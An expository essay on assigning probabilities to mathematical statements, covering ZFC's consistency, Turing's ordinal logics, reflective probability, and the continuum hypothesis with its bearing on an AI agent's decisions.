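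Suppose both forecasters would have given ZFC even odds of being consistent a hundred years ago. If one thinks a hidden contradiction has a 20 percent chance of being found each decade, its chance of staying hidden for ten decades is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. Her probability that ZFC is consistent is now 1/1.107, or about 0.90. If the other thinks the chance per decade is 50 percent, the same calculation gives about 0.999. The forecasters may therefore disagree only about how quickly people find contradictions, and other formal systems provide evidence about that. But this evidence omits contradictions that nobody has found, which makes discovery look faster than it is.

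An observer can also check each forecaster's record on other statements. Aaronson (2018), in *Incompleteness ex machina*, first put the probability that e + π is irrational at 99.99999 percent. At most one of e + π, e + 2π, e + 3π and so on can be rational, and he saw no reason why it should be the first. When a reader questioned his confidence, he lowered it to 99.99 percent, because he expected to get at least one of 10,000 equally obvious questions wrong. Similarly, a forecaster who assigns 0.999 to each of many statements should be wrong on one in a thousand of them. This tests the forecaster's general judgement, and someone who passes could still be wrong about ZFC.

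### What logicians and doubters believe

Logicians seldom give a numerical probability that ZFC is consistent. The set theorist W. Hugh Woodin has predicted that in the next 10,000 years nobody will find a contradiction in certain theories much stronger than ZFC. This shows great confidence that no contradiction will be found, but it doesn't directly give a probability that the theories are consistent.

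Some mathematicians have doubted even that PA is consistent. In a 2010 lecture, the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky asked his audience to take seriously the possibility that it is inconsistent. In 2011, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a proof that it is, but Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk found an error, and he withdrew the proof within days of announcing it. ZFC proves everything that PA proves about numbers, so if PA is inconsistent, ZFC is too.

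Ultrafinitists doubt that very large finite numbers exist. Readers of *Second-Order Logic* discuss a story about the mathematician Alexander Yesenin-Volpin, who was asked whether each power of 2 in turn was real. He always said yes, but took longer each time, as if he had to count up to the number first. An ultrafinitist could agree that nobody will ever find a contradiction in ZFC while denying that "no number encodes a contradiction in ZFC" is a meaningful claim about all numbers.

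### Turing's ordinal logics

If a mathematician trusts PA, it seems that she should also accept the axiom that PA is consistent. In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens when one repeats this step. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that T₀ is consistent, and so on. The union of these theories is T_ω, and adding the axiom that T_ω is consistent gives T_{ω+1}. The subscripts are ordinals, which continue the counting past the finite numbers.

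Turing proved that every true Π1 statement is provable in some theory with the label ω + 1. His proof relies on a trick in how one describes the theory, so the result only seems to overcome Gödel's theorem.

Take Goldbach's conjecture. A program tests the even numbers in order and lists theories as it goes. As long as every test succeeds, it lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Let U be the combination of all the theories it lists, and let V be U plus the axiom that U is consistent. If the program finds a counterexample, it adds V itself to the list. (Gödel's technique for self-reference makes this circular description legitimate.)

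If there were a counterexample, U would include V, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, U would then be inconsistent. V can carry out this argument, and one of its axioms is that U is consistent, so V proves that there is no counterexample.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, V is the trustworthy theory T_ω+1 under an unusual description. But to know this, we have to know that the program never finds a counterexample, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

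Turing called the ability to make such judgements intuition. He described the judgements as spontaneous, made without conscious reasoning, and often but not always correct. He contrasted intuition with ingenuity, the skill of arranging proofs so that they depend on intuition as little as possible. In his ordinal logics, each new axiom has to come from intuition.

A module could do the same job by assigning probabilities. When a reader suggested that a computer could add unproved conjectures as axioms, Aaronson asked which ones it should add. No algorithm can always choose correctly, but he argued that an AI only needs to choose as well as people do.

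### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 and 1994. If a consistent machine lists exactly the statements of arithmetic that a mathematician can establish, there is a true sentence that it never lists. They argue that the mathematician can see that this sentence is true, so the machine does not capture everything she can do.

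The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already identified the argument's main weakness, which is that the mathematician knows only that if the machine is consistent, then the sentence is true, and the machine can prove this too. To establish the sentence itself, she has to know that the machine is consistent. Aaronson considers the argument thoroughly debunked because people are no more certain than machines that the systems they rely on are consistent.

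The argument is weaker still against a machine that outputs probabilities. A module can give the consistency of ZFC a probability of 0.99 without listing it as a theorem. Counting every statement with a probability of at least 0.99 as a theorem would not help a defender of Lucas, because Gödel's theorem applies to theories that contain all the consequences of their axioms, and this collection does not. A thousand independent statements could each have a probability of 0.99, while their conjunction, which follows from them, would have a probability of only about 0.00004. If the defender counts only statements with probability 1, Gödel's theorem may apply, but it then shows only that the module cannot be certain of its own consistency, and the module can still be confident of it.

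One could also design a sentence to defeat the module, such as "the module will give this sentence a probability below one half at noon tomorrow". Anyone who saw the module's answer could judge the sentence better than the module did. People are just as vulnerable, and a machine that saw their answers would have the same advantage over them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the example of the claim "you will assign this claim a probability below 80 percent at 10am tomorrow".

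### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Such sentences are also a problem for the module's beliefs about itself. Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truths rests on a similar paradox, "this sentence is false". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents work by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who partly get around the theorem by replacing truth with probability.

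A reasoner that knows its own probabilities exactly cannot consistently assign one to a sentence G that is equivalent to "the reasoner's probability for G is below one half". If it gives G less than one half, it knows this, so it is certain that G is true and should give it probability 1. If it gives G one half or more, it is certain that G is false and should give it probability 0.

Christiano and his co-authors ask for slightly less than exact self-knowledge. For all fractions a and b,

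if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The same reasoning still rules out every probability for G except one half, which is now allowed. The reasoner is certain that its probability for G is between 0.499 and 0.501, and equally certain for any narrower range around one half. But it does not know whether the probability is slightly below one half, exactly one half or slightly above. It gives "slightly below" a probability of one half, the same as its probability for G.

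*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* outlines the proof that such an assignment exists. Each assignment P defines a collection of all the coherent assignments that are certain of these approximate facts about P. A fixed-point theorem, related to the one behind the prices in logical induction, shows that some P belongs to its own collection. The proof does not construct this P, and if the reasoner is certain of PA, no program can compute it.

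The reasoner also cannot be certain that its own self-knowledge is this good. In the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, Christiano explains that the reasoner is certain of each instance of the rule but gives the general rule a probability of 0. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves the related result that even a very weak set of axioms becomes inconsistent if one adds the simpler rule "if you are certain of something, you are certain that you are certain of it". Let L be equivalent to "the reasoner is not certain of L". If the reasoner were certain of L, the rule would make it certain that it is certain of L, and therefore certain that L is false. It cannot be certain of both L and its negation, so it is not certain of L, which proves L. But the reasoner is certain of everything the axioms prove, so it must be certain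 of L, which is a contradiction.

Approximate self-knowledge creates a more serious problem for a mathematical intuition module, because it forces the reasoner to believe in nonstandard numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows this with a sentence H equivalent to "the probability of H is below 1". If H had a probability below 1, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore certain of H, so the probability of H must be 1. The reasoner is then certain that the probability of H is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on without end. Because it is certain of H, it also believes that the probability is below 1. The gap between the probability and 1 must then be greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary fraction, which is possible only in a nonstandard model.

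The same post shows that the weight can stay on the standard numbers if probabilities only have to add up for finite combinations of statements. The reasoner can then be certain of each statement in an infinite list without being certain that all of them are true.

*How to express self-referential probability* deals with self-reference in another way, by giving some self-referential sentences only a range of probabilities, which may be the whole range from 0 to 1. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) also offers an alternative, an oracle that answers whether a program's probability of returning 1 is above some number, and may choose its answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability is above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program returns 1 with probability one half, and neither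 answer is wrong.

Self-knowledge does not guarantee good decisions either. One reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* considered a sentence equivalent to "the probability of this sentence is below 0.1", and this sentence must have a probability of 0.1. Action A pays 10 if the sentence is false and nothing if it is true, so its expected payoff is 9. Action B always pays 5. The reader argued that an agent could meet all the conditions and still choose B, because an agent that is certain it will not take A can believe almost anything about what would happen if it did.

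### Acting on P = NP

An agent may have to act on a mathematical question even if no accepted axiom system can settle it. Dai's example is P = NP. Perhaps no proposed system can prove or refute it, but an agent still has to decide whether to look for a fast way to solve problems such as finding values that make a logical formula true.

Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at about 98 percent, which leaves about 2 percent for P = NP. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search for a fast algorithm costs $1 million, that success would be worth $100 billion, and that the search has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding if P = NP. The expected gain is 0.02 × 0.001 × $100 billion, or $2 million, so the search is worthwhile. If the probability of P = NP were 0.001, the expected gain would be only $100,000, and the search would not be worthwhile.

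The probability must also be about the standard numbers. Suppose P ≠ NP is true but PA cannot prove it. Then P = NP holds in some nonstandard model of PA. For each ordinary program and each ordinary exponent, PA can verify by calculation that the program fails on some formula. The successful "program" in the nonstandard model must therefore have a length or a running-time exponent larger than every ordinary number, so the agent could not use it.

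## The continuum hypothesis and other statements about sets

Whether P = NP is a question about what programs can do, so the answer matters to an agent even if nobody can prove it. The continuum hypothesis (CH) is about infinite sets, and it is less clear what a probability for CH would measure or how an agent could use it.

Cantor arranged the infinite sizes in a sequence ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on, where ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph. The set of whole numbers has size ℵ₀, and ℵ₁ is the next size up. A real number corresponds to an infinite string of binary digits, with two choices at each of ℵ₀ places, so the set of real numbers has size 2^ℵ₀. The continuum hypothesis (CH) is the claim that 2^ℵ₀ = ℵ₁.

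### How both answers fit the axioms

To show that ZFC cannot refute CH, Gödel described a minimal structure that contains only the sets the axioms require. Inside this structure there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers.

To show that ZFC cannot prove CH, Cohen added real numbers to a structure that satisfies the ZFC axioms. The structure he started with was countable, so someone outside it could list all its objects as object 1, object 2 and so on. The ZFC theorem that the real numbers are uncountable still holds inside it, because none of its sets is a list of all its real numbers.

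Cohen's method, called forcing, builds a new real number from finite pieces of information, such as "the digits begin 0110". The number has to meet many requirements; for example, it must differ from each real number already in the structure. One can extend any finite string of opening digits to meet any given requirement, and because the structure is countable, one can meet the requirements one after another. Every fact about the enlarged structure then follows from some finite piece of information about what was added, which let Cohen check that the ZFC axioms still hold.

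Cohen added ℵ₂ new real numbers. The ℵ₁ old ones then form a set that is larger than the whole numbers and smaller than the real numbers, so CH fails. Aaronson had long assumed that Cohen inserted the intermediate set itself. Forcing can give the real numbers almost any uncountable size in Cantor's sequence, including ℵ₁₇, though a theorem of Julius König's excludes some.

Forcing can also make CH true. *The set-theoretic multiverse* (Hamkins, 2011) compares CH to a light switch, because every structure that satisfies ZFC has an extension in which CH is true and another in which it is false.

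### Every probability for CH is coherent

If ZFC is consistent, a reasoner certain of ZFC can coherently give CH any probability from 0 to 1. Let P₁ be a coherent assignment with all its weight on structures where CH is true, and P₀ one with all its weight on structures where CH is false. For any r between 0 and 1, the mixture

P(φ) = r · P₁(φ) + (1 − r) · P₀(φ)

is also coherent and certain of ZFC, and it gives CH probability r. As in the second of Shalizi's cases, no theorem of ZFC will ever change r.

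A prior over sentences gives one value of r, but the value depends on the language. Demski's prior, for example, draws random sentences and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. Suppose we start it with the ZFC axioms and add to the language a one-symbol sentence S, defined to mean that only the sets in Gödel's minimal structure exist. If each of 20 symbols is equally likely, the process draws "S" about 20 times as often as "not S". If we ignore longer sentences that would settle S, it keeps S in about 20 of every 21 runs. Since S implies CH, the probability of CH is at least about 0.95.

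If the designer instead uses the extra symbol for an axiom that implies 2^ℵ₀ = ℵ₂, the probability of CH is at most about 0.05, even though both languages can express the same claims. The universal prior also depends on a choice of programming language, but enough observations usually make that choice unimportant. Theorems of ZFC can't make the choice of language unimportant for the probability of CH.

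### The search for a universal prior

Dai and Demski met a related problem in 2009 while looking for a prior that does not assume the universe is computable. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, argued that no prior can be truly universal. If P is any precisely defined prior and ε is a tiny number with a short definition, then "the first object to which P gives a probability below ε" is a short description of some object. P therefore gives a very low probability to a simple object, which a universal prior should not do. In another version of the argument, any prior definable in some language fails to match a prior definable in a slightly richer language.

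Yudkowsky replied that the universal prior over programs doesn't have to assume a computable universe. Its purpose is to predict at least as well as any computable method, and people presumably reason by computable methods too. Dai answered with an adversary that can do uncomputable calculations and always produces the digit, 0 or 1, to which the prior gives the lower probability. The rule "always guess 0" then beats the prior by an unlimited number of correct guesses. Yudkowsky objected that one should score probabilities rather than guesses. The prior would come to assign each digit a probability close to one half, and under a logarithmic score its total loss relative to any computable method would stay finite.

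Dai was not satisfied, because a person can use numbers she cannot compute. She might believe the next digit has a one in N chance of being 0, where N is a number she can define but cannot compute. She could still bet on 0 because she knows the prize is far larger than N. Demski thought the more basic question was which mathematical statements are meaningful, and so which language a universal prior should use.

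A few months later, in *prior over assertions*, Demski (2009) sketched a prior that favours short first-order theories over long ones. A program can approximate this prior by adding a theory's weight when it finds the theory's predictions and removing the weight if it finds a contradiction. Each theory gains and loses its weight at most once, so the approximation converges. Demski did not know whether the result was equivalent to the universal prior.

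CH itself came up in a later exchange, after Dai had suggested letting every description in a second-order set theory add to the probability of the object it describes. With an alphabet of n symbols, a description of length l adds n⁻ˡ. Someone asked what to do with the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". Dai replied that it should add to the probability of 0 if CH is true and to the probability of 1 if false. Nobody can calculate with such a prior directly. The universal prior can't be calculated exactly either, and he thought a general solution to logical uncertainty might handle both.

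An agent that gave CH a probability of q could, for instance, assign a fraction q of the description's weight to 0 and the rest to 1. This question arises for a prior over descriptions of sets but not for the universal prior over programs, since no program's output depends on CH. Dai's answer assumes that CH is either true or false.

### Three views of what CH is about

Gödel believed that CH has a truth value and that its independence from ZFC shows only that those axioms are incomplete. He hoped that mathematicians would find new, well-supported axioms that settle it. W. Hugh Woodin has worked on this programme for decades, and Peter Koellner's *The Continuum Hypothesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about 2011) surveys the results. On Gödel's view, a probability of 0.3 for CH, like a probability of 0.3 for Goldbach's conjecture, is a degree of confidence that the statement is true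 in the intended structure.

Hamkins believes that there are many universes of sets, all of them real, and that CH is true in some and false in others. He therefore calls CH a settled question, answered by what set theorists know in detail about where it holds and where it fails. On his view, asking for the probability of CH is like asking for the probability of rain without naming a place. One can ask for the probability of CH in a particular universe, but the share of universes in which it is true is undefined until someone assigns weights to them. Hamkins allows people to prefer some universes to others, but a preference is not evidence that CH is true.

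He also argues that CH cannot be settled by what he calls the dream solution, which is to find an obviously true principle and prove that it implies CH or its negation. Set theorists have worked for decades in universes where CH holds and in universes where it fails, so they would take such a proof as a reason to doubt that the principle was obviously true. He returned to the argument in *Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (2012).

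His main example is an argument that Chris Freiling published in 1986. Suppose a function f assigns a countable set of real numbers to each real number, and two people throw darts at the number line, hitting x and y. Since f(x) is countable and y is a random point, y almost certainly misses f(x). By symmetry, x almost certainly misses f(y). Freiling's axiom requires only that, for every f, at least one pair x and y exists with y outside f(x) and x outside f(y).

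If CH were true, one could order the real numbers so that each has only countably many before it. Let f(x) contain x and everything before it. For any two numbers, one comes before the other, so at least one dart always lands in the other's set. Freiling's axiom therefore implies that CH is false. Mathematicians did not accept this as a solution because they knew of many sets to which one cannot consistently assign a size or a probability, and they did not trust an intuition about darts that didn't account for such sets.

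A second example is the claim that a larger set has more subsets than a smaller one, which many mathematicians find obvious. The claim is consistent with ZFC if ZFC is consistent, but Hamkins reports that set theorists almost never accept it as an axiom, because they know many structures in which it fails. A module that learned from mathematicians' intuitions about axioms would therefore get different answers from set theorists than from many other mathematicians.

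The broadest version of this view counts every structure that satisfies ZFC as a legitimate universe. Koellner points out that "ZFC is consistent" is then neither true nor false, since it fails in some of these structures, yet the proof that such structures exist assumes that ZFC is consistent. A narrower version counts only universes that forcing can reach from one another. These all contain the same natural numbers, so every statement of arithmetic is still definitely true or false. Woodin has an argument against this version too, but it relies on an unproved conjecture. Hamkins is willing to doubt that there is a unique structure of natural numbers, and he expects that someone will eventually find a version of forcing for arithmetic.

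The logician Solomon Feferman thought that CH is not a definite question. In *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?*, Feferman (1997) calls this a "gut feeling", but one he has reasons for. CH would be definite only if a fixed totality of all sets of real numbers existed independently of us, and he rejected this as "completely implausible metaphysics". He compared set theory to fiction. Some claims about Hamlet are true and others are false, but the play leaves many questions open, and nothing outside it could answer them. He also doubted that mathematicians worked on CH as they worked on the Riemann hypothesis. His impression was that they mostly studied how CH relates to various axioms.

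Feferman later gave this idea a precise form. He proposed a set theory that uses ordinary logic for claims about sets already given but doesn't assume that every claim about all sets is either true or false. He counted a statement A as definite if the theory proves "A or not-A", and conjectured that it does not prove this for CH. Rathjen (2016) proved the conjecture in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories*. The indefiniteness of CH therefore follows from Feferman's starting point, but someone who thinks "every set of real numbers" is already a clear idea has no reason to adopt his theory. Critics also reply that his standard, that a concept be clear enough to make questions about it definite, is itself vague.

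### Three probabilities that one number can hide

A person who is unsure which of these views is right needs more than one probability. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that CH has a truth value, and a 0.3 chance that it is true if it has one. Then:

- CH is true: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- CH is false: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- CH has no truth value: 0.40

Her probabilities for "true" and "false" add up to only 0.6, but in a coherent assignment the probabilities of CH and not-CH must sum to 1. A module that outputs a single number for CH therefore cannot represent her doubt. It would need a separate probability for the claim that CH has a truth value, which is a claim about set theory rather than a sentence in the language of sets.

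She can also estimate how likely mathematicians are to adopt an axiom that settles CH by, say, 2100. This is an ordinary prediction that people could bet on. Feferman could have given it a reasonable chance while denying that CH has a truth value, and a follower of Gödel could be certain that CH has one but doubt that people will ever agree on what it is. Shivaram Lingamneni argues that no programme in contemporary set theory promises to settle CH in a genuinely realist way. Blue writes in *What is it to be a solution to Cantor's Continuum Problem?* that mathematicians now widely regard the problem as one for philosophers. Both claims are reasons to assign a low probability to adoption in the near future.

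The adoption of an axiom may also be only weak evidence that it is true. Hamkins (2024), in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, imagines a history in which mathematicians made a few discoveries in a different order and came to see CH as necessary even for calculus. They develop a rigorous theory of infinitely small numbers early on and need CH to show that there is only one such number system. If the axioms people accept depend this much on historical accident, a forecast of what they will accept is little evidence of which axioms are true.

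### How consequences can support an axiom

Philosophers distinguish intrinsic reasons for accepting an axiom, which come from the idea of a set itself, from extrinsic reasons, which come from what the axiom implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* calls the case for certain axioms about infinite games the strongest current example of extrinsic justification.

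In these games, two players take turns choosing the infinitely many binary digits of a real number. The first player wins if the number is in a given set A, and otherwise the second player wins. The game is determined if one player has a strategy that always wins. The axiom of choice implies that some games are not determined, but the sets A in the known examples are very irregular. Projective determinacy is the statement that the game is determined whenever A is a projective set. A projective set is one that can be built from simple regions of space by repeatedly taking projections (shadows) and complements.

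*Believing the axioms II*, a 1988 paper by Penelope Maddy, quotes leading supporters of determinacy who denied having any direct intuition for it. The paper describes the defence of determinacy, before some discoveries of the 1980s, as purely extrinsic, meaning that it rested on the axiom's consequences. The axiom answers questions that ZFC leaves open, such as whether every projective set has a well-defined length, and its answers form an orderly theory.

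Discoveries in the 1980s connected determinacy with large cardinals. A large cardinal axiom states that there is an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. The simplest example is an inaccessible cardinal, a size so large that the sets below it form a structure satisfying ZFC. Koellner (2010), in *Independence and Large Cardinals*, calls such axioms a canonical way to climb from weaker theories to stronger ones. They have some intrinsic support, because one can see them as extending Cantor's sequence of sizes. Donald Martin and John Steel proved that sufficiently strong large cardinal axioms imply projective determinacy, so two lines of research with quite different motives had arrived at the same theory. Large cardinals also prevent forcing from changing the answers to questions about projective sets.

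One can object that this evidence is circular, because nobody can check independently that every projective set has a length. But sometimes a consequence can be checked. In 1970 Martin used a large cardinal axiom to prove that the game is determined for a simpler class of sets, called Borel sets. In 1975 he proved the same result in ZFC alone. This is Pólya's pattern, in which a conjecture gains support when one of its consequences turns out to be true. If someone gave the large cardinal axiom a probability of 0.5, and thought the result had a 60 percent chance of being true if the axiom was false, her probability should have risen to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63. (The numbers are invented.)

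Gödel had hoped that large cardinal axioms would settle CH as well. Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that the standard ones cannot, because forcing can make CH true or false while preserving the large cardinals. Koellner notes the irony that Gödel's programme fails exactly at CH, the test case he chose for it.

Projective determinacy implies that no projective set is a counterexample to CH, meaning that none has a size strictly between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. Martin thought it very doubtful that this is evidence for CH. The proof shows that every uncountable projective set contains a copy of the Cantor set, which is as large as the set of all real numbers. The axiom of choice implies that some other uncountable sets of real numbers contain no such copy, so the projective sets are not a representative sample. The same difficulty arises in judging open conjectures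 from the ones that people have managed to settle.

### Experts who changed their minds

In the 1990s Woodin proposed an axiom called (*). Roughly, it says that if forcing could make certain statements about sets of size at most ℵ₁ true, then they are already true. It implies that there are ℵ₂ real numbers, so CH is false. Woodin supported this with a more general theorem. If there are enough large cardinals and a strong form of his Ω conjecture holds, then some axiom answers all questions about sets of size at most ℵ₁ in a way that forcing cannot change, and every such axiom implies that CH is false.

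Around 2010 Woodin changed his mind and came to believe that CH is true. Set theorists had long studied minimal structures that resemble Gödel's but also contain large cardinals. Each of these structures excluded some larger cardinals, so nobody wanted to adopt an axiom saying that every set belongs to it. Woodin found that if such a structure can contain a supercompact cardinal, one of the larger kinds, it will also contain every larger kind that set theorists know of. An axiom saying that every set belongs to the right structure of this kind, now called Ultimate-L, would be compatible with all these cardinals and would imply CH.

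The argument is incomplete because nobody has constructed the structure. Koellner adds that some rival axioms have the same advantages, and at least one of them would make CH false. Woodin hoped that a comparison with the theory of determinacy would show which axiom was right.

The most important later result pointed towards his old view. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that a strong form of Martin's maximum, another popular axiom that makes CH false, implies (*). According to *How many numbers III*, a forum post, the two axioms had seemed irreconcilable. *How many numbers exist III*, another post in the series, describes the result as pointing compellingly to ℵ₂, against Woodin's case for ℵ₁.

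How much the proof should change someone's probabilities depends on what she already believed. If A implies B, then A can't be more probable than B. Suppose she had given the strong form of Martin's maximum a probability of 0.5 and (*) a probability of 0.2. After the proof, she has to raise the second number, lower the first, or do both. People who admired both axioms could see the connection as support for them. Someone who doubted (*) now had a reason to doubt Martin's maximum too. *How many numbers IV* reports that Koellner doubts (*) because it makes a very large collection of sets mirror a much smaller one in a way he finds strange. Woodin praised the proof but still thought that (*) was "doomed".

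New large cardinals have since weakened Woodin's case for CH, which is one of the main arguments for it. In 2024 Juan Aguilera, Joan Bagaria and Philipp Lücke defined exacting cardinals, whose existence implies that some sets have no definition of a certain general kind. The Ultimate-L axiom implies that every set has such a definition, so it is incompatible with exacting cardinals. The three also proved that if a particular combination of large cardinals is consistent, then a conjecture central to Woodin's programme is false. These results do not refute CH, since forcing can still produce models where it holds and models where it fails.

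These results changed opinions about CH by showing what various axioms imply, without proving or disproving CH itself. Einstein similarly became more confident in his theory when he learned that it explained Mercury's orbit. A module could imitate this kind of learning if it assigned probabilities to the axioms. But such probabilities can be unstable, since the leading expert on one argument against CH later came to favor CH.

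### Why CH cannot affect arithmetic

Assuming CH never helps to prove a statement about the natural numbers. Suppose that ZFC together with CH proves an arithmetical statement A, and take any structure that satisfies ZFC:

1. By forcing, the structure has an extension that satisfies ZFC and CH.
2. A is true in the extension, because ZFC and CH prove it.
3. Forcing adds no new natural numbers, so A is also true in the original structure.

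A is therefore true in every structure that satisfies ZFC, so ZFC proves A without CH. The same argument works for the negation of CH, and it still works if we add standard large cardinal axioms to ZFC, because the forcing preserves them. So neither CH nor its negation can help prove Goldbach's conjecture or P ≠ NP.

Large cardinal axioms do have new arithmetical consequences. If there is an inaccessible cardinal, some structure satisfies ZFC, so ZFC is consistent. The consistency of ZFC is a Π1 statement that ZFC cannot prove unless ZFC is inconsistent. A coherent reasoner that gives the existence of an inaccessible cardinal a probability of 0.9 must therefore give the consistency of ZFC at least 0.9, and a contradiction in ZFC would refute both. A calculation could refute CH or its negation in this way only if it also showed that ZFC was inconsistent.

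### When CH matters to a decision

In the first version of Dai's decision theory, the agent cares only about the execution histories of certain programs. Every claim that a program has a particular history is arithmetical, so the agent's expected utilities involve no probability for CH. Two agents that agree about the histories will make the same choice even if one gives CH a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.99. Learning that CH is true would not settle any further claim about the histories.

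Coherence alone doesn't rule out an odd connection between the two subjects. For example, a coherent reasoner could be certain that CH is true exactly when ZFC is consistent. If it then accepted an axiom that implied CH, it would also become certain that ZFC was consistent. But no theorem supports such a connection, and a designer has good reason to avoid it.

The agent's probabilities for large cardinal axioms, by contrast, can affect its choices because these axioms have arithmetical consequences. Suppose someone offers it $1 if a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC is still running after a trillion steps. If an inaccessible cardinal exists, ZFC is consistent, so the more confident the agent is that one exists, the more it should be willing to pay for the offer. A forecast of which axioms mathematicians will adopt could also affect its choices, because what mathematicians do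 is part of the world.

Allowing for uncomputable physics does not by itself make CH relevant. Demski wanted a prior that would let an agent recognise a device that determines whether any given program ever stops. Whether a program stops is a fact of arithmetic, so CH cannot affect the device's answers. CH could matter only if the universe, or the agent's preferences, involved something like arbitrary sets of real numbers.

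Dai's final proposal allows such preferences, since the agent may care about every mathematical structure. Suppose the agent values policy A at 1 whatever the sizes of infinite sets, and policy B at 3 if some set of real numbers has intermediate size and at 0 otherwise. If q is the agent's probability for CH, then B's expected value is 3(1 − q), and the agent should choose B when q is below 2/3. This expected value is 1.5 when q = 0.5 but 0.6 when q = 0.8, so the agent should choose A in the second case.

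The agent needs a value for q, and the three views lead to different designs. If Gödel was right, q is a belief about a fact, and evidence about new axioms can improve it. If Hamkins is right, both kinds of universe exist, and the agent has to decide how much it cares about each. That weight replaces q and belongs in the agent's utility function, so a better mathematical intuition module would not help to find it. If Feferman was right, the value of B depends on a question that has no answer, and the designers would have to replace that preference with one that has a definite meaning.
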